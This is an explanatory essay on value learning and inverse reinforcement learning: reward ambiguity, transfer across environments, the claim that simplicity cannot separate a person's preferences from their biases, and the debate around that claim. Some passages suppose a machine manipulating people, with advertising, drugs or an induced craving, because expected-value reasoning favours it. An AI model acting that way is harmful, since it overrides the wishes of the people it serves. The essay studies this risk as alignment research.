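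In practice, nobody answers every possible question. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the options they cover. Each comparison for a language model is between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to that prompt would fit the data equally well.

### Combining sources

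Adding a second source of evidence doesn't always help. For example, a learner with unlimited noisy comparisons of whole mornings gains nothing from also watching the woman, because the comparisons already determine how she would behave. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if each source can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other cannot, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. This is because a reward function must fit both sources, and each source rules out some candidates that the other allows.

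One example combines the Q-values of actions with the returns of complete episodes. Q-values rule out potential shaping, but they average over chance outcomes, so they don't show how good each outcome was. Returns distinguish the outcomes but don't rule out all potential shaping.

The theorem guarantees a shorter list, but the list may still be long. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, and they suggest varying the environment instead. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could realistically remove all the ambiguity from inverse reinforcement learning, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

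### A test for whether the rest matters

A learner can live with a long list if the doubt that remains is harmless. With f(R) again standing for the evidence that a reward function R would produce, let g(R) be the answer to the task at hand if R were true. The evidence is enough for the task when, for any two reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Evidence passes this test if all the reward functions that fit it give the same answer to the task. Suppose the evidence is the woman's behaviour when the café is always open, and the task is to report how much she values leaving with a coffee. The evidence fails, because one column gives 3 and another gives 0. It would pass if the task were to plan her morning in the same town, since every column gives the plan of going by the café, getting the coffee and leaving.

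Many designers want to plan in the same environment, and Skalse and colleagues show that most of the common data sources are enough for this. These include the total scores of whole paths, Boltzmann comparisons of paths or fragments, and demonstrations from perfect, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy people. With unlimited data of any one of these kinds, a learner can pick any remaining candidate, compute the best policy for it, and get a policy that is also best under the true reward function. Unlike in the coffee machine example, the prior doesn't affect the decision, because all the candidates have the same best policy.

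The remaining candidate reward functions may imply very different reasons for the woman's trips to the café but the same actions for helping her. A household robot that stays in the home where it learned could then stop trying to determine which one is correct.

Noiseless comparisons are an exception. Suppose she always prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing, with coffee worth 10 and nothing worth 0. A machine has to choose between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or nothing. The gamble is worth 5, so the machine should choose tea if tea is worth 6 and the gamble if tea is worth 4, but her ranking is the same in both cases.

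The encouraging result also assumes that the machine finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues note that real learning algorithms often don't, and that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. A perfect demonstrator's behavior doesn't show whether the direct route to the office is worth 0 or −1,000 to her. The difference doesn't matter if the machine never takes that route. But a machine that takes it by mistake once in a hundred mornings loses an average of 0.017 a morning if the route is worth 0, and about 10 if it is worth −1,000.

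### When the world changes

A learner may also have to act in an environment where it has no evidence. Rolland and colleagues show that evidence from two environments is enough to plan in a third exactly when watching the person in the third would rule out no more reward functions. After learning how the woman behaves when the café is always open and when it is open half the time, a learner could plan for a café that opens one morning in four. It could not plan for an office that sometimes sends her home, because how much she likes being at home would then matter for the first time.

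Their experiments show that this condition can hold even when the reward function remains ambiguous. In a grid world where wind pushes the agent, evidence from four wind patterns was enough to plan for any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment, evidence from two levels of economic volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict the firm's behaviour at 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for rewards that can depend on where a step leads. It applies to any two environments with the same states and actions, where some actions' possible results have different probabilities in each. Whatever the true reward function is, and whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the second environment, some reward function gives exactly those averages there and still fits the person's behaviour in the first environment perfectly.

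The barista from the last section shows why. He gets the woman's order right 8 times in 10, and her behaviour shows only that ordering is worth 3 on average. If x is the reward for the right drink and y for the wrong one, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 3. Ordering from a better barista, who gets it right 9 times in 10, is worth 0.9x + 0.1y. That equals 100 if x = 197 and y = −773, and −100 if x = −203 and y = 827, and both pairs satisfy the first equation. A solution exists for any value we choose for ordering from the better barista, because two different sets of probabilities cannot be multiples of each other.

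These rewards are absurd, and the theorem doesn't imply that a learner would settle on them. If the learner may assume that every reward lies between −10 and 10, then with the better barista, ordering could be worth between about 2.1 and 4.6, so little is lost. But if the new barista gets only 1 order in 10 right, ordering could be worth anything from about −8.4 to 9.1, nearly the whole range allowed. A limit on the size of rewards therefore protects the learner much better against small changes than against large ones.

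The theorem covers every source that a learner could in principle calculate from Q-values, including all three kinds of demonstration. It doesn't cover comparisons of actual outcomes, because the woman can say how much worse the wrong drink is. But these comparisons include only outcomes that were possible when she was asked. If a new environment contains new outcomes, the learner's assumptions determine their rewards.

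The ambiguity also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If they depend only on the state and the action, ordering is worth 3 under any barista and this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues warn that this restriction may not hold for the person, and it doesn't guarantee transfer even if it does. When the café opens one morning in four, setting out is worth −0.325 under the first account in the café table, so the woman should go straight to the office, but it is still worth 1.7 under the second.

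If those rewards instead depend on reaching the café, the two accounts agree again. Both give setting out a value of 0.85 when the café opens half the time, and both predict 70 visits in 100 mornings. Changing the café's hours could not show which account is correct, but it also could not make them recommend different actions. Whether an ambiguity is dangerous therefore depends partly on what the analyst allows rewards to depend on.

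This matters most for a very capable machine, because its actions would change the environment it learned in. A navigation system that suggests a different road barely changes the town, but a machine that redesigns the town changes the consequences of nearly everything its residents do, and may create outcomes that none of them has experienced. It could also gain control over things that nobody could influence before. The woman's choices never depended on whether she likes rain, but a machine that could control the weather would need to know. The encouraging result for planning in the same environment does not cover these cases.

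Economists face a milder form of this problem and still make useful predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then calculated what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such predictions rely on assumptions about the form of people's preferences. For example, the reward function in Rolland and colleagues' investment model was ambiguous until they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, after which the evidence determined it exactly.

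A capable machine could also learn from the changes it makes. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one person in a changing environment can replace observing several people in different ones, as long as the person's reward function stays the same. A machine could make a small change, watch how people respond, and check whether the remaining candidate reward functions lead to the same decision about the next change. But it would learn how people respond to a change only after making it, which is too late if the change cannot be undone.

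## Telling preferences from mistakes, and why the simplest explanation does not do it

The examples so far usually gave the learner the coffee drinker's planner and left only her reward function to infer. But nobody knows a real person's planner. People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to cravings, often in patterns that no simple noise formula captures. A learner watching a real person therefore has to infer both what she wants and how she goes wrong from the same evidence.

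Systematic mistakes can limit what a learner can infer about someone's preferences, even if the learner knows exactly what the mistakes are. With hyperbolic discounting, for example, a day's delay matters a lot if it starts now and hardly at all if it starts a year from now. Someone who discounts this way may plan every evening to skip tomorrow's coffee, and then drink it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such people generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy for them, so the encouraging result about planning in the same environment doesn't extend to them.

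### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of a known planner altogether. They write

p(R) = π

where R is the person's reward function, p is her planner and π is her policy. They give the learner every advantage. It knows how the world works, and it knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it can already predict all her behaviour. Its only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. They call a pair (p, R) *compatible* if it produces the policy.

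The two accounts of the coffee drinker are such pairs. In W, a coffee is worth 1, a morning without one is worth 0, and her planner picks the better option. In C, a coffee is worth −1, and her planner takes any coffee within reach, whatever its worth. Under both pairs, she drinks coffee every morning.

Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because her answers are also behavior and so part of the policy. Suppose she says she wishes she could quit. In one planner-reward pair, she wants to quit, and her planner leads her to say so frankly but keep drinking coffee out of weakness. In another, she enjoys coffee and the sympathy she gets for complaining about it. Her answers were informative in the earlier examples only because the learner assumed a formula for how she answers.

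Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π.

The evidence therefore rules out no reward functions. It rules out a planner only if that planner would not produce the behaviour under any reward function, as with a planner that never chooses coffee. Under the assumption that she was Boltzmann-rational, the remaining reward functions differed mainly by one free number per state. Without that assumption, they also include ones under which she loves coffee, hates it, or cares only about the café's wallpaper.

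Economists had already reached a similar conclusion in 2007, when Kőszegi and Rabin pointed out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that any behaviour is consistent with any claim about which situations are good for a person, even if she never makes a mistake. They call the theorem behind this "mathematically trivial". In their extreme example, a person always picks cake over a painful early death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. Her choices can't reveal this because they show what she prefers within a set of options, not how she feels about having that set.

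In their more realistic example, someone might refuse to give up access to sweets because giving it up in advance would mean admitting weakness, and yet be happier if the sweets weren't there. Similarly, the coffee drinker might turn down an offer to remove her coffee and still be better off if the machine removed it unasked.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, go further and imagine a person who consistently acts to minimise their own happiness, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices are orderly, so an economist could derive a coherent set of preferences from them, but those preferences would rank the options that make the person least happy the highest.

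### What a wrong split can cost

Since any reward function could be the true one, a cautious machine might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for machines that receive a faulty reward signal, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to value learning by treating the person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best policy.

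The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Suppose the machine follows some policy that earns a return of G under R, where the best possible return is M and the worst is m. Its regret under R is M − G. Under −R every return changes sign, so the machine earns −G, the best possible return is −m, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to

(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m

which is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. One of the two must be at least half of that. If we choose R to make M − m as large as possible, it follows that every policy risks at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have.

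Suppose a machine decides on which of ten mornings the woman gets coffee. Under R, a morning with coffee is worth 1 and a morning without it is worth −1. Under −R, the values are reversed. If she gets coffee on k mornings, the regret is 20 − 2k under R and 2k under −R. Serving coffee every morning therefore gives a regret of either 0 or 20. The safest choice is coffee on five mornings, which gives a regret of 10 under both reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example in which a machine moves between two states and only one of them has any value. Without information about which one, the machine can do no better than alternate, and it loses half of the attainable value.

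This bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that −R is likely. A machine with a prior that strongly favours R could reasonably serve coffee every day, but the prior would then determine the decision, as it did for the coffee machine.

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the machine can influence the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could override a person's motives, for example with manipulative advertising or drugs. Afterwards she eagerly pursues something new. Either she now wants it, or the machine has made her act against what she wants. Everything she does fits both explanations.

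Suppose her ordinary life is worth 10, and the machine could give her a craving for tap water. Her life with the craving satisfied is worth 1,000 if the craving counts as a want, and 9 if it doesn't. If the machine assigns a 1 percent probability to the craving counting as a want, the expected value of creating it is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91. That is more than 10, so a machine that maximises expected value creates the craving. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn more generally that a machine trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise for them.

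### Why new environments do not help

Observing the woman under different conditions helped a learner that knew her planner. When the café's hours changed, the learner could work out what a coffee was worth to her, but only by assuming that she was Boltzmann-rational under both sets of hours. Without that assumption, her planner could be one that produces 85 visits in 100 mornings under one set of hours and 59 under the other, no matter how much she values coffee.

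The same applies to any number of environments, because we can treat them as one large environment in which the first state determines where she wakes up. The two-line proof applies to it unchanged.

Armstrong's 2021 post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives an example with more realistic mistakes. A bidder at a chocolate auction thinks milk chocolate is worth €40 and dark chocolate €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0. Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10 and hearing 0 lowers it by €10, an effect psychologists call anchoring bias. The bidder therefore bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate and €40 or €20 for dark chocolate.

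Now suppose the bidder really prefers dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and milk chocolate at €30. The auctioneer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet", which raises the bid by €10, and the dark as "sour", which lowers the bid by €10. The bids are the same as before. They are also the same if the bidder has no anchoring bias but enjoys naming numbers close to one they have just heard. Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that produce these bids.

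An experimenter could try to separate some of these explanations by letting the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. A bidder who is unaware of having an anchoring bias might choose at random, while one who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose 0, to get that pleasure at a low price. A random choice might therefore suggest a bias, but the bidder could instead have no bias and enjoy both naming nearby numbers and choosing at random, and the result of any other experiment could also be explained by adding a preference in this way.

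The patched explanation seems contrived, and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. A learner might be able to do the same.

### Looking for the shortest description

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It is the standard response to results like Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. For instance, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but a scientist who prefers simple curves can still make good predictions.

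Armstrong and Mindermann apply the principle to planners and reward functions using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million nines have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. A learner can turn this into a prior by halving a candidate's probability for every extra bit of program length. An explanation 20 bits shorter than its rival then starts out about a million times as probable.

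The complexity of a pair (p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both parts. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because anyone who has the pair can run the planner on the reward function and get the behaviour. But some pairs come very close to this limit without saying anything sensible about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such *degenerate* pairs:

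| Pair | What it implies about the coffee drinker | What a machine would do in her place |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does | Anything, since nothing matters |
| (p_g, R_π) | She always does exactly what she wants, even when she spills the coffee | Whatever she would have done |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She always does what she wants least | Anything except what she would have done |

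The planner p_π ignores the reward function and outputs her policy. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives a reward of 1 for doing what she would do and 0 for anything else. The last pair reverses both, so its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her own action has a reward of −1 while the others have 0. R_π is closely related to the logarithm of the policy, which van der Laan and colleagues showed can serve as a reward function for a person whose choices are noisy. Both reproduce the behaviour perfectly but contain no information beyond it.

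By Proposition 7 in the paper, all three are among the simplest compatible pairs. The proof starts from the shortest compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy. Putting that policy inside a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward function that is zero everywhere, gives (p_π, 0). In an ordinary programming language, these steps take only a few extra lines. The other two pairs take about as little code. The greedy planner needs a loop to find the best action, and R_π only needs to check whether an action matches the policy.

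If c is the largest number of bits that these steps can add, then each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. This bound is rigorous, but whether c is small depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which c is small enough to satisfy our intuitions. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

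A peer reviewer of a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) asked for an upper limit on this constant. If the constant is large, being within that many bits of the shortest pair means little, because the number of possible programs doubles with every bit.

*Proposition 8* compares the sensible pair with its own opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function and then does what p would do. Applying it to −R reverses the reward function twice, so

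−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. The double reversal costs at most c bits, and since reversing twice more gets back to the original pair, neither pair can be more than c bits simpler than the other. Sometimes the difference may be close to zero. "Choose the highest number, with coffee at 1" and "choose the lowest number, with coffee at −1" are almost exactly the same length. But a machine that acts on the wrong one risks the greatest possible regret.

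Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. One idea is to count running time as well as length, since R_π is slow because the greedy planner has to recompute what the woman would do for every action it considers. But (p_π, 0) computes this only once, so it remains about as simple as the behaviour itself by this measure. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Requiring only the reward function or only the planner to be simple doesn't exclude the three pairs either, because each has at least one trivial part.

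Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a combination of two degenerate pairs, with one used for half of the states and the other for the rest, could still meet that requirement. Armstrong later remarked that two bits of extra information are enough to exclude the three pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. He added that a programmer who excluded those too would more or less have specified the right pair by hand.

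### Is the sensible pair really more complicated?

Nothing so far shows that a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair over the sensible one. Showing this requires Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is substantially longer than the shortest compatible pair. They count a pair as sensible if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They can't define this formally, because doing so would come close to solving the whole problem, so their arguments for the conjecture are mostly informal.

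One argument is that human mistakes are complicated. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that judgements about rationality vary in ways that behaviour doesn't determine. In a study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers to certain gambling problems are rational, and describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever did the splitting as well as about the person whose behaviour was split. Finally, philosophers and economists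 have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour, without success.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, another post from 2021, Armstrong restated the case by claiming that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than all of their behaviour. In the chocolate auction, someone who knows every bid still needs about 2.6 more bits to pick out one of the six explanations. A sensible pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own best policy in every state, which is a complicated set of facts. Under the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

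### The objection that this would also rule out physics

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that these arguments don't support the conjecture. They show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible pair might be the shortest way to produce it.

With a chess program, a learner that tried explanations from shortest to longest might well find the sensible one first. A table of the program's moves in every possible position would be far too long to write down. The shortest description of its behaviour is probably something like "search ahead for moves that lead to a win", which is a planner and a reward function. The degenerate pairs also have to describe this behaviour, and the shortest way to do so is to include the same search for a win. So (p_π, 0) becomes "make the moves that a search for a win would find", with a reward of zero.

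A description can contain more information and still be shorter. The instruction "search for a win" contains information about the program's goal that a list of its moves doesn't, but it is far shorter than the list. A commenter on *Learning human preferences*, a later post by Armstrong, gives an example from ice hockey. Teams switch ends at the start of the second period, and every player starts moving the other way. A description of the game that includes the net each team is trying to score in needs only one small change at that point. Treating preferences as a separate part can make behaviour easier to describe, which is one reason people talk about preferences.

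Kokotajlo's other main argument is that the same reasoning would prevent us from finding the laws of physics. Let L be the laws, C the initial conditions of the universe and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. This equation has degenerate solutions too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that lists every event, or they could contain the whole list, with laws that do nothing.

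Both solutions are only slightly longer than the shortest one, for the same reason as before. Both also give useless answers about what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, because a law that just lists what happened gives the same result whatever the conditions. Yet most scientists trust simplicity to lead them to the real laws, so an argument that simplicity can't distinguish real laws from such lists must have gone wrong somewhere.

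Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor isn't enough to find people's preferences, but he argued that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't shown this.

### What Armstrong and Shah replied

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Occam's razor can find a good predictor of a person or a universe without identifying which part is the planner and which is the law. Shah accepted that the shortest description of the universe might give wrong answers to hypothetical questions. If it gave right ones, that would be because physics really does run on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. Shah would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

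Shah also argued that if many pairs are about equally simple, the right one is unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that this treats the choice as a lottery. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory gives one that is about as simple, but the original is still shorter. Kokotajlo seems to be right on this point, because under a prior that halves with each extra bit, even small differences in length matter. If the sensible pair were the shortest by 20 bits, the prior would make it a million times as likely as each degenerate pair.

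Armstrong defended the conjecture with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose two files are as small as possible and both unpack into the same picture, but one also unpacks into a second, intricate picture. If the second picture can't be worked out from the first, that file has to be larger. The first picture stands for the person's behaviour and the second for the facts about their biases. Kokotajlo replied that this argument is circular. If the shortest program for the behaviour already consists of the sensible planner and reward function, describing the biases as well makes it barely longer. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but thought that if there were a simple way to derive biases from behaviour, someone would probably have found it.

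That last point is fairly weak evidence. Nobody has found the shortest program for any person's behaviour, so it isn't surprising that nobody has found preferences inside it. A better reason to believe the conjecture is that evolution had no need to separate search from goals in people, as a programmer does in a chess program. Kokotajlo expects that a mature science of the mind would describe people as having many components, and that people would still debate which of them a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. If so, the shortest program for the behaviour won't come with its preferences marked. The conjecture is probably true but unproved.

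The comparison with physics fails for a different reason, which Armstrong explains in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. A theory could say that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but the choice makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same orbits. With preferences, however, two explanations that predict the same behaviour can imply that a machine should do opposite things. Under W the machine should guarantee the woman's coffee, and under C it should remove the coffee.

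One reader of the post pointed out that someone who cared about the angels might act differently if they believed in them. This exception fits the rule, because the hidden part of a theory matters once somebody's values depend on it. A value learner is always in this position, since the preferences it is trying to serve are the hidden part.

This doesn't fully answer the launch codes example, where two descriptions of the universe fit all the facts and still disagree about what would have happened. But physicists have a kind of evidence that value learners lack. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different starting conditions. A value learner observes a person's planner applied to only one reward function. To test a proposed split between planner and reward function in the same way, it would have to observe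 the woman's behavior when she had all the same habits of thought but wanted something else.

### Which steps survive

The first theorem and the regret bound hold, but they show only that a learner with no assumptions about the planner can't rule anything out. Proposition 7 also holds, but it shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. Whether a simplicity prior would prefer them depends on the unproved conjecture.

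Proposition 8 is the most damaging result because it applies even if, as Kokotajlo suggests, the sensible pair is the shortest of all. The opposite pair is then at most c bits longer. Kokotajlo objected that this would count against Occam's razor everywhere, since anyone can take a theory in physics and reverse it twice. That is true, but a physicist who picked the doubly reversed theory would lose nothing, because it makes the same predictions.

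A strict learner could still favour the shorter pair, even if it is shorter by only a few bits. But a difference that small could disappear if the programmers switched to another reasonable language, in which "lowest" happens to be a shorter instruction than "highest". Any advantage that the sensible pair has over the three degenerate ones could disappear in the same way. Nobody would want the choice of programming language to determine whether a system gives people what they want or the opposite.

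The commenter Veedrac raised a different objection, which Armstrong discusses in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The proposition compares mathematical functions, and it doesn't follow that a real person who competently pursues good things is as simple as one who pursues bad things and reliably fails. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We could use a scale on which hotter things have lower numbers, and simplicity wouldn't tell us which scale to use, but some things would still be hotter than others. In the same way, there may be a fact about whether someone is happy or suffering, whatever sign we put in front of the reward function.

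Armstrong replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about them, and that people naturally interpret each other this way because they evolved to empathise. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of lightning to someone who can already empathise, but the equations of electromagnetism are much simpler for a machine that can't. Armstrong thinks that a superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

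Veedrac's objection has some force, because the formalism treats a reward function as only a list of numbers. If we required a positive number to go with something like pleasure, the opposite pair would be ruled out. But this requirement is an extra assumption about what rewards are, and it doesn't follow from a preference for simple explanations. To use it, a learner would also need evidence about what goes on inside a person.

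### Whether looking inside the brain would help

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites. She calls, which fits the first if she has looked at the cards and expects to win, and the second if she has looked at Bob's confident manner and expects to lose.

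Someone who could read Alice's program might be able to tell. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two programs make the same decision here for opposite reasons. But this method only works if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains don't have named variables.

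*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. At the first, we know only what the agent does. At the second, we can see all its internal parts and how they are connected. At the third, we also know what the parts mean, such as which holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Armstrong argues that simplicity is a good guide from the first level to the second, but not from the second to the third.

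Suppose a diagram of a machine shows two boxes that both receive observations and both feed into a third box, which chooses actions. We could label either of the first two boxes "beliefs" and the other "preferences". We could also label nearly the whole machine "action selector" and only a small part "preferences", which is another version of the planner that ignores its reward function.

At Armstrong's 2020 talk, Daniel Filan asked whether we should use a richer idea of preferences than "anything in your head that affects your decisions". Armstrong agreed, and said that each requirement we add rules out more of the wrong labellings. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. He hoped that a few such additions would be enough for a machine to make sense of existing psychology research and learn the rest from it. The amount of missing information may therefore be fairly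 small, particularly for a machine that already understands human concepts, but it has to come from somewhere other than observation.

Some researchers want to use brain recordings for this purpose. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* suggests that recording a person's brain while they answer questions for half an hour would produce far more data than the answers alone, and that the extra data could narrow down the possible value functions. The post describes its proposals as very sketchy. It also points out that someone would have to match the signals to feelings. One commenter imagined doing this by comparing the signals with what people report. But a report is behaviour, so we would again have to decide whether to believe it.

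*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists inferring goals from brain data and behaviour as one of eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, but it suggests this is still far off. The number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, yet the field remains "fundamentally data-poor".

Better recordings would still be useful, because they could rule out many explanations that behaviour can't. Suppose a scan of the coffee drinker showed that one circuit makes her reach for the cup and that another is active when she plans to give up coffee. It would then be hard to argue that she wants nothing, or that everything she does is part of a single perfect plan. But the scan wouldn't show which circuit a machine should serve. Someone who thinks her considered plans are her real preferences would call the first circuit a craving,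 and someone who thinks her enjoyment matters most might call the second one guilt. The machine's designers can't choose between these views by observation alone, so they need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake.

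## Adding assumptions about human error, and what a wrong one does

Armstrong and Mindermann connect the need for a normative assumption to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without adding a premise. A value learner can get this premise from several sources, and it matters a great deal who supplies it.

### Assuming that mistakes are random

Most programmers assume noisy rationality, which means that whatever a person does most often in a situation is what they want most, and everything else is an accident. This is a normative assumption, and programmers make it when they choose the formula, though it can look like a technical detail. It implies that the coffee drinker wants coffee, since she drinks it nearly every morning.

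The assumption is easy to work with and often roughly right in narrow settings. Drivers mostly know the roads they use, which helps explain why inverse reinforcement learning could improve the routes in Google Maps.

Noisy rationality is a poor assumption when people's mistakes tend in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Under noisy rationality, the student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Psychologists know the first explanation is more likely, because people regularly underestimate how long tasks will take, but the noisy-rationality formula can't take this into account.

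### Listing particular biases

A designer can add assumptions about human error one bias at a time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for impatience and false beliefs. In their model, an impatient person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the impatience.

Say a doughnut is worth 6, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and k is 1. The doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café is 7. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/6 = 1 and the meal's is 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still 2 steps away, has a discounted value of 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. A person who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

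Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the learner assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the café. A learner that didn't model impatience inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The normative assumption here is that the undiscounted values are the real preferences and the pull of a nearby doughnut is a mistake. Psychologists supplied the evidence that people discount this way, but the modellers chose which part of the pattern to treat as the real preference. The 59 percent also depended on how much random noise they thought likely beforehand, and it rose when they made high noise less likely.

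In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) applied the same approach to language models. They fitted preferences together with possible faults, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional lapses. They warn that a method that assumes perfect choice may attribute reasoning errors to preferences. Their fuller model predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and models fitted in one game helped predict play in others.

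The researchers could also roughly check the inferred preferences, because they had instructed the language models to follow 24 different sets of priorities. The preferences broadly matched the instructions but diverged on some dimensions. Nobody can check a person's inferred preferences this way, and even here a mismatch could mean either that the method was wrong or that the language model had not adopted the priorities.

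A list can also be incomplete. It covers only the biases that somebody has discovered and thought to include.

### Learning the planner from known cases

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the list by learning the planner from data. Their method needs some tasks in which the person's reward is already known. It trains a neural network on those tasks to predict the person's behaviour from the reward. In tasks where the reward is unknown, it then looks for the reward that makes the network's predictions best match the person's behaviour.

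This requires assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks and that the rewards in the known tasks are correct. Shah and colleagues call the first assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task. The second is normative, because whoever labels the known tasks decides what the person wanted in them, and so which of the person's actions were mistakes.

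In a second version, the learner is given none of the rewards and assumes only that the person is close to optimal. It first trains its network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusts the network and its reward estimates together.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people, some with biases such as impatience or overconfidence, some with random noise, and some with both. Each simulated person moved around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. To score an inferred reward function, they had a perfect planner follow it and measured what share of the best possible true reward the planner earned.

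| What the learner did about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it, with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither | 2.6% |

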